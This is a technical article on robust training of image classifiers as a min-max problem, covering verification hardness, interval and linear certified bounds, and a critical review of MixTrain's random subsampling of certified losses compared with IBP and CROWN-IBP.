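# Stochastic approximation in min-max robust training and its effect on robustness guarantees

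## Robust training as a min-max problem, and why it is expensive

Robust training fits a machine-learning model so that it still gives the right answer when someone slightly alters its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to see. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Robust training looks for weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that leave no adversarial example within a stated distance of the data.

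Checking a single image exactly can take impractically long, and training would have to repeat the check for every image as the weights change. Practical methods replace the exact check with an estimate, and many of these estimates are random. This saves time or memory, but it can also change what can be guaranteed about the trained model.

### The inner and the outer problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that most later work uses. They took it from robust optimisation, a field whose roots they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald:

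$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the weights, and (x, y) is an input and its true label, drawn from a data distribution D. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the adversary may make, and the inputs x + δ form the perturbation set. Most commonly, each coordinate may change by at most ε, so the perturbation set is a box around x, called an ℓ∞ ball.

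The inner problem, the maximum inside the brackets, is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The outer problem, the minimum, is to choose weights that make this worst-case loss small. As Mądry and colleagues point out, a small inner maximum is itself a guarantee. If the loss stays low even under the worst allowed change, no attacker can fool the model with an allowed change. However, the guarantee requires the true maximum and covers only changes in S. A model that is robust to small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

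### A linear classifier, worked exactly

The inner problem is easy for a linear model. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) predicts +1 when the score w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. The input x = (1, 0.5) has true label +1 and a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The margin is the score times the true label, and it is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

Now suppose an adversary can move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the adversary reduces the margin most by lowering the first coordinate and raising the second. The worst input is (0.8, 0.7), where the margin is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.20 to 0.34. In general, the worst perturbation reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The inner maximum can therefore be computed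 exactly in one line of arithmetic, and robust training of a linear model takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

Without the formula, one could try corners of the box at random. The four corners have margins 0.9, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1, so a random corner is the worst one with probability 1/4. With d inputs, the box has 2^d corners and the probability drops to 2^−d, assuming no weight is zero. For MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, that is 2^−784, or about 10^−236.

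Random sampling is also unlikely to find even a moderately good corner. If the d weights have equal magnitude, random perturbations mostly cancel, and a typical random corner shifts the margin by only about 1/√d of the worst-case shift. The shift is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. For an MNIST image, the fraction is 1/28, and even the best of a million random corners typically achieves less than a fifth of the worst-case shift. A single gradient gives the sign of every weight, which determines the worst corner. Practical attacks therefore follow gradients and use randomness only to choose the starting point.

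### Why the exact problem is hard for ReLU networks

A neural network alternates linear layers with a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe an exact verification method that splits each ReLU into these two cases and handles a linear problem for each combination. With n units there are up to 2^n combinations. They verified properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with only 300 ReLUs each, but 2^300 is already about 10^90. Their solver, Reluplex, makes the problem more manageable by postponing every split it can.

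*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) builds on the hardness proof behind Reluplex to show that maximising the loss of a ReLU network over a box is NP-hard. A general shortcut is therefore unlikely, because an algorithm that always found the maximum in polynomial time would also solve a large class of problems that nobody expects to solve quickly.

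Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, includes a construction that makes the hardness visible. Take any graph, and give each vertex i an input x_i between 0 and 1. For each edge between i and j, add two ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)=|x_i-x_j|$$

The network's output is the sum over all edges. It is convex in each input separately, so moving an input to the better of its two endpoints never lowers the output. Some maximum therefore has every vertex at 0 or 1, and the output there is the number of edges that join a 0 to a 1. The maximum is 2 for a triangle, but finding it for a general graph is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut, which a network with one hidden layer can therefore encode.

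Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem much easier. Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied the smallest change that fools a network, measuring a change by the sum of its absolute coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. At 32,000 neurons ln n is about 10, though this number is only indicative because the theorem is asymptotic. Soltanalian's main result shows that the difficulty does not depend on delicately aligned weights, which a little random noise would break up. Even with noise of standard deviation 2^−11 on every weight, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless NP lies inside BPP (the problems that randomised algorithms solve efficiently).

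The outer problem looks even harder. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, while finding weights that make it robust around even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even if NP problems could be solved instantly. Verification is hard because of the ReLU. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that every verification problem in the earlier literature can be solved in polynomial time for networks whose nodes all compute the identity, since these networks are linear.

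All of these are worst-case results, and a trained image classifier is not built to encode a Max-Cut problem. Marro and Lombardi also ran a pool of seven attacks on networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The networks were small enough that they could compute the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, and the attacks overestimated it by only 2 to 5 percent on average. This is encouraging, but nobody can tell whether the attacks are still that close on a large network, where the exact distance can't be computed.

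### Bounding the worst case from below and from above

There are two ways round an intractable maximum. One is to run an attack, that is, to search the perturbation set for a bad input and record the loss there. The true maximum is at least that large, so the attack loss is a lower bound. The other is to compute a range that provably contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set, and to take the worst loss in that range. This is the certified loss, an upper bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the resulting chain:

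$$\text{attack loss}\;\le\;\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\text{certified loss}$$

Adversarial training minimises the left end of the chain. Certified training, in its original form, minimises the right end.

The certified loss that takes the least compute comes from interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. On the linear classifier above, it gives a smallest score of 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9, which is exact. From the second layer on, the limits can become too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which each lie between −2 and 2. A second layer adds them. Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, the sum also lies between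 −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated and gives −4 to 4. That range is still correct, but it is twice as wide as necessary, and the excess grows with depth.

Tighter methods track such connections by bounding the output with linear functions of the input, but they still have to approximate the ReLUs. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace each ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains its graph. If a unit's input stays on one side of zero, this replacement is exact. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the region allows an output of 0.5 at input 0, where the true output is 0.

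A high attack loss can expose a real failure, but a low one doesn't rule out failures on inputs the attack never tried. A low certified loss proves robustness to every allowed change, though a high one may be a false alarm. For example, Wong and Kolter's test never passes an input that an allowed change could flip, but it rejects some inputs that are safe.

Empirical and certified robust accuracy can be far apart. In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a small MNIST network against attacks with ε = 0.1. The network still classified 96.0% of test images correctly under attack (empirical robust accuracy), but the verifier proved no test image correct throughout the perturbation set (zero certified accuracy). The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, and a stronger verifier might well have proved more.

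According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), all the leading certified training methods now combine attacks with interval bounds. The combined loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It is used only to train the network, which a separate verifier then checks.

### Where the time and memory go

An attack is slow because it computes a gradient at every step, and it takes many steps on every batch. Each gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Wang and colleagues timed a residual network (a design in which some connections skip layers) for CIFAR-10 on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, with batches of 50 images.

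| Training method | Seconds per batch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 1 |
| Against gradient attacks | 0.306 | 22 |
| On a convex certified bound | 1.914 | 137 |

At those speeds, 60 passes through the data take 15 minutes, five hours and about 32 hours respectively. The slowest method takes that long even though it saves time by estimating its bounds from 50 random projections.

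Certified bounds take a lot of computation and memory because of the hidden units. Wong and Kolter need a lower and an upper limit for each unit before they can draw the convex region around its ReLU, and finding each limit is a separate small optimisation problem. Their algorithm works through the layers in order and, for each layer, traces every unit's dependence back to the input. For a CIFAR-10 network with 32,000 hidden units and 3,072 input numbers, this produces nearly 100 million coefficients per image, or about 0.4 gigabytes. To compute gradients, training has to store these coefficients for every image in the batch, along with further tables that link the hidden layers to one another.

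Wang and colleagues put the total memory at up to about 300 gigabytes for such a network, against 7 megabytes for ordinary training. The 7 megabytes looks low, because the weights alone take up 4.6 and leave little room for a batch of images, so the ratio of 40,000 to 1 is only a rough estimate. In 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin still call memory the practical limit on verification. They report that bounding a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights fill 4 gigabytes, took 26.8 gigabytes at its peak.

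Interval bounds avoid most of this. They need two numbers per unit where an ordinary pass needs one, and De Palma ranks them as the least computationally demanding of the bounds that verifiers use. Surprisingly, they also train better networks than tighter bounds do, which De Palma attributes to their being smoother functions of the weights. The case for sampling inside computationally demanding bounds was therefore stronger in 2018 than it is now, because the leading methods now use interval bounds and their computation goes mainly to the attacks.

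### Stochastic approximation, bias and variance

The theory of optimising with random estimates goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They imagined an experimenter who wants to find the level θ at which an unknown increasing function M reaches a target α. The experimenter cannot compute M(x), but can run an experiment at level x whose result y is random and equals M(x) on average. Their rule for choosing the next level is

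$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n)$$

The method raises x_n a little if the result is below the target and lowers it otherwise. The step sizes a_n must shrink at the right pace, for example as 1/n. Their sum is then infinite, so the search can reach θ from any starting point, and the sum of their squares is finite, which limits the accumulated noise. Robbins and Monro proved that x_n converges to θ in probability if the results are bounded and M is nondecreasing with a positive slope at θ.

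Ordinary neural-network training has the same shape. M becomes the gradient of the average loss, the target is zero, and the noisy result is the gradient on a small random batch of examples. (A network's loss breaks the monotonicity assumption, so convergence needs other arguments.)

The method finds θ only if y equals M(x) on average. Suppose M(x) = 2x and α = 6, so that θ = 3. If the results average 2x + 1, the search settles at 2.5 instead of 3, however many steps it takes. The bias of a random estimate is its average error, and its variance measures its spread around its own average. More samples reduce the variance but not a bias that every sample shares.

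In the linear example, the worst margin is 0.9, but the margin at a random corner averages 1.5, so a random corner estimates the worst margin with a bias of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging a thousand random corners removes nearly all of the spread but leaves the estimate near 1.5. By contrast, the average certified loss on k randomly drawn training examples is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole training set, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/k.

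Maximisation can also turn unbiased noise into bias. Suppose two inputs both have loss 1, and each measurement is independently off by 0.1, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Each measurement is unbiased, but the larger of the two averages 1.05, because it is too high whenever at least one error is upwards. Min-max training takes maxima repeatedly, so unbiased measurements do not ensure an unbiased result.

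### What to sample, and what the result can promise

Several parts of the min-max problem lend themselves to sampling:

- Training examples. Compute the expensive certified loss for a random few and the ordinary loss for the rest.
- Directions inside a bound. Certified bounds contain long sums of absolute values, and random projections can estimate these without the full table of coefficients.
- Attack starts. Begin a short gradient search at a random point of the perturbation set.
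- Data distributions. In some formulations the adversary shifts the whole distribution of the data, and a small batch has to stand in for that distribution.
- Noise. Add random noise to the input many times and let the classifier vote. The samples estimate how the vote would go with unlimited draws.

For any of these estimates, it matters most whether it errs above or below the true worst case, and whether it is used only in training or also in the certificate. A random-start attack can only underestimate the worst case, so a low value from it does not prove that the true worst case is low. A bad estimate used only in training can produce bad weights, but it cannot invalidate a later proof about those weights. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they compute sound bounds over the full data only to measure the finished network. If the certificate also uses a random estimate, its guarantee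 must account for that estimate's chance of error.

Robustness guarantees differ in strength. An exact certificate is a proof of robustness for one trained model on one input, and it involves no random estimate. The proof holds even if the bound it uses is loose, as interval bounds are. Each new image needs a new run of the verifier.

A high-probability certificate also concerns one input, but it has up to a stated probability of being false because it is computed from random samples. De Palma uses this difference to distinguish deterministic verifiers from randomised smoothing, the voting method in the list above. If each certificate may be false with probability 0.001, up to ten in 10,000 could be false on average, with no indication of which ones.

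A marginal guarantee bounds the error rate averaged over inputs, not the error on any single input. A model with an average error of 5% can still fail on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data. Sinha and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the loss, bounding the population's average loss under the worst shift of the data distribution within a given distance. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the training data, which is about 95% for t = 3. They warn that it may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, because it grows with the size and complexity of the model.

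## Computing the certified loss on a random subset of examples

Training on a certified loss is slow because the bound has to be computed for every image in every batch. The most direct way to speed it up is to compute the bound for fewer images. Wang and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as stochastic robust approximation, one of two parts of a training method called MixTrain. The other part is a loss that mixes certified and ordinary training. They reason that the bound only has to guide the weight updates during training, and that a random sample of images may be enough for that.

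### The training procedure

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which MixTrain processes in batches of 50:

1. Take a random batch, run the network on all 50 images and average the ordinary loss.
2. Pick k of the 50 at random. For each one, bound the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set and compute the loss at the worst outputs the bound allows. Average these k certified losses.
3. Add the two averages with weights 1 − α and α, and take one gradient step on the network's weights.
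4. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), measure accuracy on a sample of training images. If it is above a target, raise α by 0.05. Otherwise lower α by 0.05.

For a batch B of m = 50 images and a random subset K of k images, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in B}L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\;+\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in K}L(d_\epsilon(x_i),y_i)$$

Here f_θ(x) denotes the network's outputs at the unaltered image, and d_ε(x) denotes the worst outputs possible under the bound when the adversary can change x by up to ε. Wang and colleagues compute d_ε with symbolic linear relaxation, which encloses each unit between two parallel linear functions of the input. Step 2 would work with any other sound bound. They start with a tiny ε and raise it to its full value over the first ten epochs, because bounding a barely trained network takes longer.

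The objective includes the ordinary loss because accuracy and certified robustness conflict. Wang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network on a certified loss for 60 epochs and then switched to ordinary training. The ordinary loss fell and the certified loss rose. Reversing the order had the opposite effect. The rule for α is a crude way to balance the two losses. Suppose the target accuracy is 70% and α starts at 0.5, as it did in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Epochs at 72% and 71% raise α to 0.60, and an epoch at 68% lowers it to 0.55. On MNIST, where high accuracy is easy to reach, they started α at 0.8.

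The paper defines the accuracy in this rule on training images but explains the rule in terms of test accuracy. If the rule was applied using test images, the reported test results are slightly optimistic.

Wang and colleagues use k in two ways. In their derivation, k is the number of images drawn from the whole training set, so k = 1,000 out of 50,000 gives one image per batch. In their experiments, "k = 1" means one image per batch, whereas under the first definition it would mean one image per epoch. From here on, k is the number of images drawn per batch.

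### Bias and variance of the sampled loss

Fix the weights and one batch, and let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_m be the certified losses of its images, with mean ℓ̄ and variance σ². The sampled loss is the average over K. Each image lands in K with probability k/m, so the expected value of the sampled loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{k}{m}\,\ell_i=\bar\ell$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every k, including k = 1. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the same argument makes the sampled gradient unbiased too. Its spread is another matter. For k images drawn without replacement,

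$$\text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{m-k}{m-1}$$

The first factor gives the usual 1/k decline. The second corrects for drawing without replacement and reaches zero at k = m, when the subset contains every example.

In an invented batch of 50 images, 40 have a certified loss of 0.5 and ten have a loss of 3. The mean is (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 3)/50 = 1, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 2² = 1. With k = 1, the correction equals 1 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is 0.5 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, so it is correct on average but never close to the true mean. With k = 20, the variance of the estimate is (1/20) × (30/49) = 0.031 and its standard deviation is 0.17, compared with 0.22 without the correction.

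The correction makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the batch is itself only a sample and training needs the average over all 50,000 images. If the whole training set has the same mix of losses as the batch, the estimate of that average has a standard deviation of 0.14 when bounding a full batch of 50 images, 0.22 when bounding 20, and 1 when bounding one. Going from 50 images to one therefore multiplies the variance by 50 and the standard deviation by about seven.

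Each sampled image's certified loss is still an upper bound on that image's worst-case loss, but the sample average may not be an upper bound on the average worst-case loss of the batch. In the example, the estimate for k = 1 is usually half the certified average, and it could easily be below the true worst-case average. This does not invalidate a later robustness proof, because the verifier computes a new bound for each test image.

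As evidence that sampling works, Wang and colleagues plot the certified losses of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images next to those of all 50,000. The two distributions look nearly identical, with most losses between 0 and 2. This is expected because the average of 1,000 losses with a spread of about 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.03. But with k = 1, it takes a whole epoch to collect 1,000 images, and the weights change after every batch. Each step uses a single certified loss, and the plot doesn't show that one loss is a reliable estimate of the average.

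At k = 1, each image has a 1 in 50 chance of selection in each epoch, so the probability that it is never selected in 60 epochs is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. Training therefore never computes a bound for roughly 15,000 of the 50,000 training images. At k = 20, it computes a bound at least once for practically every image.

### How certified accuracy depends on k

Wang and colleagues varied k on a small convolutional network with 6,244 hidden units, training it on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs each time. They give ε as 0.0348 on rescaled pixel values, which is 2/255 of the full pixel range.

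| Images bounded per batch of 50 | Seconds per batch | Training time | Ordinary accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 15 min | 71.1% | 54.6% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 0.042 | 45 min | 70.7% | 54.9% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 0.078 | 1 h 18 min | 69.7% | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 0.162 | 2 h 42 min | 70.7% | 56.7% | 45.4% |

Computing the certified loss on only one image per batch gives a certified accuracy of 37.6%, which is surprisingly high for a quarter of an hour of training. Adversarial training of the same network took 3 hours 15 minutes and reached nearly the same ordinary and empirical robust accuracy (71.2% and 54.3%), but the verifier could not certify any of its test images.

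It is still 7.8 points less than at k = 20. *MixTrain* claims a large saving "without sacrificing verified robustness" in its abstract, and these results don't support that. Certified accuracy was still rising at k = 20, and there is no run at k = 50. Each additional image adds about 0.008 seconds per batch, so bounding all 50 would have taken roughly 0.39 seconds per batch, or six and a half hours in total. That run was feasible, since several others took 12 hours, and it would have shown how much certified accuracy is lost by sampling.

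Empirical robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points from k = 1 to k = 20. The extra bounds therefore probably helped mainly by making the network easier to verify, and only slightly by making it harder to attack.

The comparison also puts small k at somewhat of a disadvantage. All four runs had the same number of epochs, so the run with k = 1 got less than a tenth of the computing time of the run with k = 20. It is unclear whether more epochs would have closed the gap. For a larger MNIST network, Wang and colleagues list results for k = 1 after about one hour in one table and after 12 hours in another. The accuracies are identical, so either the extra training had no effect or both tables show the same run.

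The rule for setting α matters about as much as k does. With k = 1 and α fixed at 0.5, certified accuracy was 30.9%. Letting α adapt raised it by 6.7 points, to 37.6%, without computing any additional bounds. This may overstate the benefit of adapting, because in their other tests a larger fixed α raised certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy, so a well-chosen constant might have recovered part of the gain.

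### Comparisons with other certified training

The main competing method in 2018, by Eric Wong and colleagues, estimates a bound for every image from 50 random projections. Wang and colleagues gave both methods 12 hours per network. MixTrain used k = 20 on the small networks, k = 1 on the large MNIST network, k = 10 on the two larger CIFAR-10 networks and k = 5 on ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

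| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy: projections | Ordinary accuracy: MixTrain | Certified accuracy: projections | Certified accuracy: MixTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 98.6% | 99.5% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 91.2% | 94.0% | 57.8% | 60.1% |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 86.6% | 96.6% | 53.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.0348 | 62.5% | 69.4% | 47.5% | 48.2% |
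| CIFAR-10, large | 0.0348 | 61.9% | 74.1% | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 0.0348 | 58.1% | 71.3% | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-200, residual | 0.007 | 14.4% | 26.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

MixTrain has the higher certified accuracy in seven of the eight rows. The exception is the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1, although the text of *MixTrain* claims a win on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network. MixTrain's gains in ordinary accuracy are larger and more consistent.

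MixTrain and the projection method differ in the bound they use, in whether the loss includes an ordinary term, and in how many images they bound. Nobody ran the projection method on a random subset, or MixTrain's bound on every image, so the accuracy gains can't be credited to sampling alone. The ordinary term probably accounts for most of the gain in ordinary accuracy, because Wang and colleagues report that MixTrain loses that advantage at α = 1.

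The saving in time is easier to attribute. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the projection method took 0.248 seconds per batch. By the estimate above, MixTrain's bound on all 50 images would take about 0.39 seconds, so its speed must come from sampling. The size of the saving differs between two tables. In the ablation, MixTrain took 0.162 seconds per batch at k = 20. In the 12-hour comparison, it took 0.087 seconds on the same network, supposedly also at k = 20, which is closer to the ablation's time for k = 10.

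A 12-hour limit also favors speed over the quality of the final network. On the residual CIFAR-10 network, the projection method took 1.914 seconds per batch and completed about 23 epochs, while MixTrain completed more than 150. On ImageNet-200, the projection method took 3.392 seconds per batch and MixTrain took 0.396, so MixTrain completed over eight times as many steps. The projection method's network, which scored 5.1%, had barely learned to classify. The comparison of 19.4% with 5.1% is the relevant one for someone with one graphics card and half a day, but it does not show that sampling would train a better network than bounding every example, given enough time.

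The headline speed-up has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues measured how long the projection method needed to match MixTrain's certified accuracy, stopping after 24 hours. On four networks it got there:

| Network | MixTrain | Projections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, ε = 0.1 | 55 min | 3 h 59 min | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 1 h 25 min | 3 h 35 min | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 4 h 28 min | 13 h 14 min | 3.0 |
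| CIFAR-10, residual | 4 h 36 min | 15 h 53 min | 3.5 |

In the other three cases, all on MNIST, the projection method had not matched MixTrain's accuracy when time ran out, so the table lists the ratios as "more than" 24, 28 and 36. The average of all seven ratios is about 15, which is the source of the abstract's "15 times". The three large ratios depend on the time limit. A 12-hour limit would have halved them, and a 48-hour limit might have doubled them. The unfinished runs do count in MixTrain's favour, because they show that the projection method struggled to reach those accuracies at all. But 3 to 4 is the better measure of speed. Elsewhere *MixTrain* puts the saving at 10 times and at 36 times. One of the measured times is hard to reconcile with the 12-hour results. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the projection method reaches 48.2% in 3 hours 35 minutes in one table, but only 47.5%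 after 12 hours in another.

Wang and colleagues also state that bounding 1,000 of 50,000 images cuts the computation to 2%. This figure can apply only to computing the bounds, and even there it does not always hold. On the large CIFAR-10 network, training with k = 1 took 0.239 seconds per batch, about 20 times as long as ordinary training, and k = 10 took only slightly longer, at 0.268 seconds. Most of the additional time on that network seems to be fixed, so sampling fewer images does not remove it.

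The memory saving is better supported. For the small CIFAR-10 network, ordinary training used 553 megabytes, MixTrain 869 and the projection method 17,960. For the large one, they used 621, 5,335 and 39,840. Across five networks, MixTrain used 5 to 21 times less memory than the projection method, about ten times less on average. For the large networks, it needed one graphics card and the projection method needed four. The conclusion of *MixTrain* states a 50-fold saving, which is larger than any of its measurements show.

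### Interval bounds for every image

Sampling images is useful when each bound takes a lot of computation. But about a week before *MixTrain* appeared, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) had shown in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds, which take the least computation, could train better networks than more computationally demanding bounds.

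Interval bound propagation stores a centre μ and a radius r for every number in the network. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and offset b, the update is

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The number then lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU simply acts on the two endpoints. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, so the whole bound takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes.

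A small network shows the procedure. Take the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.2 again, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2)$$

The score is h₁ − h₂, and the classifier is right when the score is positive. The input to the first unit has centre 1.5 and radius 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.9 and 2.1. The input to the second has centre 0 and the same radius, so it ranges from −0.6 to 0.6, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is positive, so the bound certifies the input.

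The true minimum is 0.9. The bound is lower because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which occur at different inputs, (0.8, 0.7) and (1.2, 0.3) respectively.

Earlier attempts to train on such loose bounds had gone badly. One was DiffAI, by Matthew Mirman and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues included in their 12-hour comparison. In seven tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it failed to converge three times and reached zero certified accuracy twice. Gowal and colleagues got training on loose bounds to work by using a better loss, a tighter treatment of the last layer and a more gradual schedule.

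A certificate depends on the difference between the output for the true class and the output for another class. Gowal and colleagues subtract the two corresponding rows of the last weight matrix first, then bound the difference directly. If they bounded the two outputs separately and then subtracted, the same hidden unit could take a different value in each bound.

Their loss has the same form as MixTrain's, with weight κ on an ordinary term and 1 − κ on a certified term, except that the certified term covers every image in the batch. κ falls from 1 to 1/2 on a fixed schedule rather than in response to accuracy, while ε grows from 0 to its final value. In their ablation, the schedule for ε was indispensable.

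The method works because training adapts the network to the bound. Interval bounds are very wide on an untrained network, but training tightens them. For the interval-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval bounds alone certified 91.8% of test images, and a near-exact solver with a ten-minute limit per image certified 92.0%. MixTrain's best result at that ε was 60.1%, although on a smaller network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, interval training reached 50.0% with the solver, no better than MixTrain's 50.4%, and interval bounds alone certified only 44.1%. Interval training's big advantage was therefore at large perturbations.

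Sampling became less attractive with interval bounds because it saves much less time than it does with the projection method. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for interval bounds on every image, and 2 minutes for the projection method. If the cost of bounding is proportional to the number of images, bounding one image in 50 would cut the projection method to about 4 seconds, making it about 30 times faster. It would cut interval training to about 1.5 seconds, making it just over twice as fast. The variance would increase 50-fold in both cases.

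### CROWN-IBP

Interval training remained temperamental. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, training on interval bounds alone often diverges, because the bounds are so wide at the start that the certified loss gives the optimiser little to work with. Their remedy, CROWN-IBP, adds one tighter bound per image. (CROWN is an earlier verification method based on linear bounds.)

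It works in two passes. A forward pass computes intervals for every hidden unit, as above. A backward pass then starts from the final score and replaces each ReLU with a linear function, layer by layer, until the score has a lower bound that is linear in the input. The intervals from the forward pass determine which linear functions are valid.

In the small network, the first unit is always active, so h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ exactly. The input z₂ of the second unit ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. The straight line through the ReLU's values at those endpoints lies above the ReLU in between, which gives h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.3. Substituting z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂,

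$$h_1-h_2\;\ge\;(2x_1-x_2)-0.5(x_1-2x_2)-0.3\;=\;1.5x_1-0.3$$

The x₂ terms cancel, and the minimum over the box is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is the true minimum, whereas intervals alone gave 0.3. The backward pass doesn't always give the exact minimum, but it always accounts for how the hidden units depend on the same inputs.

Full linear methods such as Wong and Kolter's run a backward pass for every hidden unit to obtain the intermediate bounds. For a network with L layers of n units, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes about L × n times as much computation as a forward pass. CROWN-IBP takes the intermediate bounds from the interval pass and runs backward only from the outputs, which reduces the factor to the number of classes. With five layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, the factor is 10 instead of 5,000.

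Actual training times differ less, but the gap is still large. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their bigger MNIST networks on a single graphics card in 17 minutes with interval training, about an hour with CROWN-IBP, and 45 hours with the projection method. Across their networks, CROWN-IBP typically took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as interval training. CROWN-IBP needs the backward pass only while ε is growing, as the loss shifts gradually from the linear bound to the interval bound. The mixed bound is valid because any weighted average of two valid lower bounds on the score is also a valid lower bound.

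Starting with tighter bounds improved the final networks. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues certified 33.1% of test images with CROWN-IBP and at best 29.2% with interval training. At ε = 2/255, where they kept the linear bound to the end, they certified 54.0%. Their training ran for 3,200 epochs on 32 Google TPU cores, while MixTrain reached 50.4% after 12 hours on one graphics card, so CROWN-IBP's lead is less impressive than it looks.

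A bound that is usually tighter can certify fewer images on a given network. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with interval bounds at ε = 0.3 and verified it with several methods. Interval bounds certified 89.3% of the test images, while CROWN, which is usually much tighter, certified 34.7%, and the bound from Wong and Kolter certified only 2.2%. Networks become easy to verify with the bound used to train them. This may partly explain DiffAI's poor results in the MixTrain comparison, since Wang and colleagues trained it with intervals and verified it with a different bound.

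### Whether anyone still samples images

Zhang and colleagues mention MixTrain as an attempt to speed up training on linear bounds, but say training is still slow. MixTrain remained in use for a while, and *HYDRA* (2020), which studies how to delete most of a network's weights without losing robustness, treats it and CROWN-IBP as the two leading certified training methods.

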